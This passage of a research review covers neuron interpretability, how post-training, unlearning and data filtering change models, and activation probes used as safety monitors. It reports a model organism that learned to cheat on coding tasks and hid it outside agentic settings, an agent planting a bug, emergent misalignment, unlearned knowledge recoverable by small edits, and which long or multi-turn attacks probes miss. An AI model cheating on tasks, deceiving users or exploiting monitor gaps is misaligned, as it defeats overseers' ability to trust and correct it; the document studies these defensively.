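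He then retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were responsible for polysemantic neurons, the neurons in the smallest versions should have been the most jumbled, because those versions had the least room. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has several for particular kinds of car.

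In language models with gated MLPs, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. Cammarata counts the signs separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

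These figures depend on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, and he thinks most apparent polysemanticity arises this way. But someone who knew only that the neuron responds to "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself". He also acknowledges that the share depends on how weak an activation one counts, and he presents the number as a rough guide.

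The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues tests neurons more strictly, by asking whether descriptions of them lead to correct predictions. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the researchers used it in three tests:

- Given the description, a language model judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
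- The researchers ablated a neuron and then put back activations simulated from the description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- Agents wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most demanding. Random text is an easy comparison for a Colorado neuron because it rarely mentions Colorado. Telling Colorado from Wyoming would be harder. The results are also best for strong activations, where the researchers found most of a neuron's influence. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one that mainly handles Colorado but has a rare second use for tornadoes.

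In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read each neuron's outgoing weights as words. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by these inputs, but its only output effect is to make "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John.

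In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Cammarata measured something different. A neuron could pass Shone and Dunlap's test and still respond to a long list of situations that share only a word. Their figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, which can identify only concepts that are single tokens.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provided further support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a computation could be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. About 100 neurons controlled whether a verb agreed with its subject.

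These findings don't show that neurons are readable in every model. *Darkness Visible* (2026) identified 27 neurons in GPT-2 with clear individual roles and classed about 3,040 as entangled. Anyone who used GPT-2 to predict how readable neurons would be in Qwen3-32B, a much larger and more modern model, would have been too pessimistic. A model's age, design and training quality may matter more than its size, and the tools for reading neurons have also improved.

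### Fewer neurons in proportion, but more of them

Tigges and colleagues took their measurements from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It examines how many neurons each model has to keep active on a token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the rise in Goodfire's experiment.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because the total grew much faster than the share fell.

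| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when its neurons are counted differently. In this mixture-of-experts model, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, about 7.8%, and left a separate, always-on expert untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, according to inneratom-ai. It needs 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together.

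Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of how these models sort their input. A router sends each token to a few experts, so a neuron in an expert for code sees mostly code and seems specialised. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

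These results are consistent with Cammarata's main claim, because 286,000 neurons could each have one clear job. But they show that an explanation can be very long even if every part of it is clear. At one second per neuron, reading the descriptions of the neurons needed for a single token would take a person more than three days. The 100 neurons for verb agreement suggest that many tasks involve far fewer, but verb agreement is a simple task.

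### From readable parts to complex behaviour

The stronger results so far concern single neurons, facts and points of grammar. Safety researchers want to explain more complex behavior, such as a model's decision to cover up a forbidden action halfway through a long task. Finding neurons with clear meanings has not yet led to an explanation on that scale, and knowing what every neuron means would not be enough by itself.

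testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, goes back to the original reasons for this research, which were to explain problematic behaviour in unexpected situations and if possible to anticipate it. A study of neurons on ordinary text may therefore miss what matters most. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's results hold for their unpublished designs, though its author expects at least some of the work to transfer.

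Some practical evidence supports the other side. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models by their apparent meaning and used them without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in model organisms, although finding a behaviour doesn't explain how the model produces it.

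### Where superposition may remain

The dispute is mostly about MLP neurons, and superposition may still occur elsewhere in the same models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, which has far fewer entries than the neurons that write to it. She argues that the MLP layers have less need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The burden of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also points to Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small language model, in which the MLP layers had fewer active parts than neurons.

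If she is right, the toy model represented the stream reasonably well but was misleading about the neurons. The weights would still be hard to read, because two unrelated features can seem connected when their directions overlap slightly in the stream. Turner, Wu and Batson call these connections interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Anthropic had seen likely cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens. But nobody had shown that these connections were useless, so Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer in which they could measure how much each connection affected the output and whether it helped.

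This is a good use of a small model, because it let researchers study a puzzle from the larger model, Haiku, with measurements that would have been impractical in Haiku itself. They still have to test their findings on Haiku.

A deeper doubt is whether features are directions, as the superposition hypothesis assumes. If a direction stands for one concept, adding more of it should give more of that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a language model do four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that a direction's label can be wrong at untested strengths or in untested combinations, but Hewitt searched for these vectors on purpose, so they don't show that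 models normally work this way.

### When a small model is evidence about a large one

How much a small-model result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely that result would have been anyway. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(result | large model works this way) / P(result | it doesn't)

Suppose researchers find a pattern in every small model they examine. If this result was 90% likely given that the large model shares the pattern, and 30% likely given that it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 3, so even odds that the large model shares the pattern become 3 to 1.

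The toy model had fewer dimensions than features and was trained to keep as many features as it could. It would have learned a pentagon whether or not Claude or Qwen stores features in superposition, so the result is little evidence about those models. The experiment did show that superposition can happen and identified conditions that favour it, which made superposition in large models a good hypothesis. Many researchers then treated the hypothesis as established, partly because polysemantic neurons seemed to confirm it, although such neurons have other possible causes.

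Results that follow from a transformer's design are much safer to extend to large models. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream in a model of any size, and the query-key and output-value products describe an attention head in Chinchilla as exactly as they describe one in a one-layer model. These facts need no new experiment if the large model has the same design, but outsiders can't be sure that it does when the design is unpublished.

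Trends across many sizes are the next best evidence, particularly for models close to the range tested. The number of neurons needed per token rose with size in all four dense families, so we can reasonably expect it to rise in a somewhat larger model. But by the figures in the table, each doubling of a model's weights raises the number by about 58% in Gemma 3 and only 18% in Granite. At those rates, a model with a trillion weights would need between 2 and 11 times as many neurons per token as one with 27 billion. The trend is therefore evidence that the trillion-weight model would need more neurons, but any estimate of how many more is a guess.

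A particular circuit found in a small model is usually only a hypothesis about a large one. Models can often do a task in several ways, and which one a model learns depends on its data and training, as the two solutions to addition show. The test in the large model should be able to prove the hypothesis wrong. Lieberum and colleagues learned more from replacing the answer labels A to D with random letters than from asking ordinary questions.

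Safety findings from small models need the most caution, especially when the finding is that something bad didn't happen. The 7-billion-weight Chinchilla showed no sign of a circuit for choosing letters because it couldn't do the task, and a small model may likewise show no evaluation awareness because it can't distinguish a test from ordinary use. A developer who finds that an 8-billion-weight model never behaves differently under test therefore learns very little about whether a model a hundred times larger does. A property can also weaken between successive models from one developer. Lindsey reports that the written reasoning of the newest models is a poorer guide to what they are doing.

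## What do trained-in guardrails change inside a model?

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a deployed model from producing harmful output. Developers can build guardrails into the weights, supply them as text for the model to read, or run them as separate programs around the model.

| Guardrail | Where it acts | What happens when someone else runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | On the weights, by keeping some material out of training | It stays, but further training can supply the missing material |
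| Safety training and unlearning | On the weights, by changing what the model has learned | It stays, but further training or direct edits can weaken it |
| System prompt | On the activations, through the context | The new operator can replace it or leave it out |
| Filters around the model | On the text going in or coming out | The new operator decides whether to have any |

Safety training rewards honest and harmless replies, and unlearning is meant to remove something a model has learned. A system prompt is an instruction the operator puts before the conversation, such as "Don't give medical advice". Like the rest of the context, it affects the activations but not the weights, so it has no effect on a conversation that doesn't include it. Filters usually check text, though some read activations, and they can block a request or send it to another model.

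### One model, two products

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products that run on the same model, both launched in June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas and limited access to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

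The November versions follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Mowshowitz's commentary on the models' safety documentation, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that the models differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive on Mythos.

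If a tester sends Fable 5 a hundred requests for help with hacking and gets a hundred harmless replies, that is good evidence about the product but weak evidence about Fable's weights, because Opus 4.8 may have written the replies. But an inspector who studied only the weights couldn't tell Fable from Mythos. Anyone making a safety claim therefore has to specify whether it covers the weights or the whole product. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, draws a related distinction between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will give that knowledge to a terrorist.

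Anthropic can keep its outer safeguards in place because it controls access to the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, whoever runs them chooses the system prompt and the filters. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.4 terabytes, and Forkast points out that people can copy them and run them on isolated machines, where no one can monitor them centrally. Moonshot can't recall those copies. The UK's AI Security Institute, as quoted by The Decoder, warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer of such a model can pass on only the guardrails in its weights, so it matters what those guardrails change inside the model.

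### Before and after post-training

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a Claude model with its base model, the version trained to predict text but not yet post-trained. The researchers gave both versions the same prompts and examined their activations with the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say.

In one prompt, a user mentions taking Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the post-trained model's list included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and "safe" and "safely" when it was 1,000 mg, a standard dose. The base model's list had "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model than in the base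 model while it was still processing the user's message.

The two versions gave similar replies to these prompts, so post-training had mainly changed when the concepts appeared. The base model usually represented them only once the reply began, possibly because it still had to predict what the user would write next. A post-trained model doesn't have to do this, so it can use its activations at the user's tokens to prepare the reply.

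When a system prompt told the post-trained model to play a character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens at the token that opens the model's turn. They didn't when the system prompt identified the model as Claude, and they never ranked high in the base model. In another test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of goals, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had not preferred. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, although in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given.

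These results come from reading the model's internals without changing them, so they don't show that the words affected the replies. Post-training also teaches a model to hold conversations, follow instructions and write code, so the comparison can't separate the effects of safety training from those of the other training.

A different experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* isolates safety training better. It uses a model organism that other researchers had trained in stages. They first trained it on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on coding, during which it began to cheat often, and finally gave it safety training. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent.

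The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts, made its reply begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the lens output. A version trained without the documents or the reinforcement learning showed almost none. The count was already high after training on the documents, rose further after the coding practice, and fell only partly after safety training. On prompts unrelated to coding, the models behaved well and the lens showed no sign of the problem in any version, so an inspection using only those prompts would have missed it.

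### Training on reflections the model never writes in use

Counterfactual reflection training, which the same Anthropic researchers introduced, trains a model on what it would write if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Safety training normally rewards good behaviour directly.

The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten thousand tasks and stopped each run at a random turn. They added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and had the model answer it using twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then removed the principles and trained the model on the interrupted task, the question and the answer, computing the loss only on the answer.

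Training therefore never rewarded the model for finishing a task honestly. But having relevant concepts active when the question arrives helps the model predict a reflection about honesty, and those concepts might also affect what it does when no question is asked.

Two benchmarks tested this without asking the model to reflect. The first used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself, and the model had to write a progress report. The second used 100 role-plays in which the system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

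After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens before the model began its answer. The researchers then ablated the directions for 176 such words on the first benchmark and 63 on the second.

| | Planted bugs | Planted bugs, words ablated | Role-plays | Role-plays, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
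| Difference | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

On the planted bugs, ablation removed nearly all the benefit of training but left the original model's score unchanged, so it does not make every model less honest. This is much stronger evidence than a list of words, because it links a specific internal change to better behaviour. The role-play results are less clear, because ablation also made the original model worse and three quarters of the difference between the models remained. Most of the improvement in the role-plays must depend on something other than those 63 words.

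### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

Later training can also undo good behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues cited evidence that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal state, and looked for a similarly small part that might explain emergent misalignment.

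The OpenAI researchers first showed that the problem extended beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one area at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. GPT-4o's earlier safety training gave little protection, since a version without it became about as misaligned. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini, however, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one.

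To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts:

change in feature i = average fᵢ after fine-tuning − average fᵢ before

They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered the original model with each. Ten had a particularly strong effect on misbehaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining data. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

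Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these characters in pretraining. A malicious character would plausibly write insecure code, so making that character more active lowers the loss during fine-tuning. It also makes the model show the character's other habits.

The toxic persona feature also became noticeably more active before tests showed any misbehaviour. Its activity had already risen when 5% of the examples were bad, while misbehaviour appeared only once about 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they knew what misbehaviour to look for, they had prompts that reliably produced it, and the fine-tuning was brief.

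The damage was also easy to reverse, at least on the surface. After 35 training steps on secure code, misalignment had almost disappeared. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. Training in an unrelated area seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing the narrow training that caused it.

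In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features for deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. They searched a million web documents for the origins of the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

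A shift towards a darker character may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. When the researchers asked models to play various people, the activations of the model trained on insecure code varied along fewer directions than the original model's, especially in the last layers.

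### Unlearning that hides knowledge

If a model's knowledge could help someone carry out an attack, a developer may want to remove the knowledge itself. Shone and Dunlap tested whether unlearning does this. They used WMDP-cyber, a standard multiple-choice test, to examine public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. The study covered 23 models and 1,987 questions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report.

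In the usual test, a model must choose the letter of the right answer, and some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. For example, a harmless question might be which port secure websites use by default, with the options 22, 80, 443 and 25. A model might choose the letter for 22, yet give the text "443" a probability of 3% and each of the others 1%. The usual test would count this as forgotten, although the model still gives the right answer the highest probability.

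By this second test, 14 of the 23 models still put the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The researchers found two ways in which unlearning seemed to hide knowledge. In some models, the answer formed in the middle layers, but other activity suppressed it near the output. This resembles the two-unit network, where zeroing an outgoing weight spoiled the output but not the hidden activations. In other models, text about cybersecurity acted like a trigger that disrupted the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test seemed to work this way.

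Interventions supported both explanations. In several models with about 460,000 neurons, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier behaviour made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In models produced by two other methods, the right answer ranked first on 32–47% of questions. Cancelling a single overall shift in the activations raised this to 72–84%. Such small changes would be very unlikely to bring the answers back if training had erased them.

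The study covers one subject and a set of public research models, and picking the right answer from four options is much easier than using the knowledge in an attack. The results also don't show that the other nine models had lost the information, since the test may have missed it. Hiding knowledge can still be safer than leaving it freely available when a company controls access to the model, but it offers less protection once anyone can download and alter the weights.

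Other researchers reached similar conclusions without examining individual neurons. In 2024 Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts to recover information that had looked forgotten on standard tests. They succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

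Unlearning may work better when followed by further training. A method described by MATS, a research training programme, adds noise to a copy of an unlearned model, then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Since those outputs don't display the unwanted knowledge, the copy has less chance to recover it. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing power.

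### Leaving material out of training

Filtering training data avoids having to find and erase knowledge that is already in the weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that the way trained models are organised keeps developers from cleanly removing a single ability, and that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested pretraining data filters of different strengths and measured what the resulting models knew about hazardous biology. The version that best resisted tampering combined a strong filter with further safety measures after pretraining.

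Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. The company also published an account of how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. But Maier points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the weights were not yet available at that point, so nobody outside the company could check its figures.

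It is unclear how much hacking knowledge the filter kept out of the weights. Maier writes that the new model has the same base as its predecessor, K3, and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the filter probably came too late to affect what K3 had already learned in pretraining, and the result is weak evidence of what filtering from the beginning could achieve.

Even a perfect filter would leave related skills in place. In CTC Sentinel's example, a model that can reason like a chemist will understand explosives. Similarly, a model that can find and fix software faults has much of what it needs to exploit them. Removing enough material to prevent misuse could therefore make the model less useful to defenders.

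*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reserve hazardous knowledge for trusted users. The method, GRAM, trains a model so that this knowledge collects in separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. Products like Fable and Mythos could then differ in which weights they use as well as in their outer safeguards, and a company that publishes its weights could leave out the hazardous modules. This works only if the rest of the model hasn't learned the same things, which inspectors would have to check by testing the model with the modules removed.

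## Can readings of activations serve as guardrails?

Most filters around a model read its text, and a good filter needs its own language model to do this. If the second model is as capable as the first, checking every conversation can double the cost of the service. An activation monitor avoids most of that cost because it uses activations the first model has already computed. Google and OpenAI use such monitors in their products, and Anthropic has tested one on a month of live traffic.

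### Scoring every token

The monitor is usually a probe, which works alongside the model:

1. The model processes a token and computes its residual stream as usual.
2. The monitor copies the stream x at one or more layers and computes a score, such as w · x + b.
3. It combines this score with the scores of earlier tokens, since one token rarely settles whether a request is harmful.
4. If the result crosses a threshold, the system blocks the reply or sends the conversation to a second check.

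*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed by a linear probe and a separate classifier. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

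A probe can do well with so little computation because the large model has already processed the text. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes matched the performance of a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes probes for Llama-3.3-70B that performed about as well on unfamiliar datasets as language models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

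Running a probe on live traffic takes some engineering. A server processes tokens from many users in one batch, so the software has to work out which row of numbers belongs to which request. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a library that does this and offers two ways to run a probe. An inline probe can stop the reply, but generation has to wait for it:

added time per step ≈ (number of activations read) × (time to copy one + time to score it)

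As an invented example, if copying a layer's activations takes 0.1 milliseconds and scoring them takes 0.2, an inline probe that reads three layers adds 0.9 milliseconds per token, or about half a second to a 500-token reply. An asynchronous probe runs in the background and adds no delay, but the user may see harmful text before the probe flags it. If an inline probe takes too long, the operator also has to choose between letting the reply continue, which keeps the service running, and stopping it, which is safer.

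### Why a single alarm is not enough

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, a monitor that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 95 | 9,999 |
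| Also flagged by a second check with the same error rates | 90 | 100 |

The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

If the service blocked every request the monitor flagged, it would block about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

A second check raises the share of correct alarms to nearly half. It can be slow and expensive because it runs on only 10,094 requests, about 1% of the total. The five harmful requests that the monitor missed never reach the second check, so operators have a reason to set the monitor's threshold low and accept more false alarms from it.

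The last row of the table assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. But both might wrongly flag a student's question about a famous computer break-in. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% of the requests it received, instead of 1%, 2,000 false alarms would remain instead of 100.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a difficult area because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The probes read one layer near the middle of the model, and the simplest of them averages the scores of all n tokens:

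score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Averaging token scores fails when a short harmful passage sits in a long prompt. Suppose each of the ten tokens in a harmful passage scores 8, almost every other token scores −1, and the monitor flags any prompt whose combined score is above 0. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

| Prompt | Average | Highest token | Highest average of 10 tokens in a row |
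|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage and 10 harmless tokens | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmful passage and 9,990 harmless tokens | −0.99 | 8 | 8 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens, one of which happens to score 8 | −1.0 | 8 | −0.1 |

The average misses the passage in the long prompt, but the highest token score doesn't change however much harmless text surrounds it. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe is built on this fact. It first passes each activation through a small MLP to get y, then scores it along several learned directions v₁, v₂ and so on. It keeps the highest score for each direction and adds these together:

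score = max over j of (v₁ · yⱼ) + max over j of (v₂ · yⱼ) + …

For example, if three tokens score −1, 5 and 0 along the first direction and −2, 1 and 3 along the second, the highest scores are 5 and 3, so the total is 8. Adding a million tokens with lower scores would not change the total.

The third row of the table shows the drawback. One stray token is enough to set off a false alarm, and a long prompt has more chances to contain one. The researchers therefore chose a compromise for their further experiments, which takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. (The real version uses learned weights within each group of ten.)

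| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Highest average of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks and harmless prompts that resemble them, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The other data included ordinary traffic with personal details removed and artificial conversations that become harmful over several turns. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding requests with code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

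None of the probes in the table had trained on long prompts, so those columns show how well each performed on unfamiliar input. The researchers trained another type of probe on long prompts, and it missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training took 22 times the resources. A better way of combining scores gave most of the same benefit with far fewer resources.

To combine a probe with a language model, Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds:

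- Score at or below the lower threshold: allow the request.
- Score at or above the upper threshold: flag it.
- Score in between: ask the language model.

If the probe's thresholds are −2 and 3, for example, a prompt that scores −5 goes through, one that scores 4 raises an alarm, and one that scores 1 goes to Gemini for a decision. Passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

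A cascade of this kind was also more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts were equally long, passing on 8% of them would make the cascade only about 12 times cheaper, so the two figures probably reflect different thresholds or shorter prompts among those passed on. The uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Sending more prompts to Gemini eventually made the results worse.

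### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system protects Claude against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks prompts and replies together because a reply in coded language can look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues built it in stages and paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

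| System | Compute, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

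The final system starts with a linear probe that reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score is high enough, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gave 2 and the classifier −3, for example, the result would be −0.25. The probe's output therefore still affects the second decision.

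Training the probe raised a problem, because each label covers a whole conversation but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two conversations may open with the same harmless words before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%, since half of the examples that contain it have a harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position's loss by how harmful it looked:

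weight of position t = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Here z is the averaged score before the program turns it into a probability. A position in the harmful part with z = 3 gets about 1,100 times as much weight as one in the opening with z = −4, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with little penalty. The same rule heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

The researchers ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That 0.05% includes any harmful queries, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries.

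Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The compute saving is clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. No attacker found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

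The probe and the classifier worked better together than either did alone. Their scores on attempted attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests they make somewhat different mistakes. This lower correlation brings the system closer to the assumption in the last row of the base-rate table.

### Finding misuse in long agent sessions

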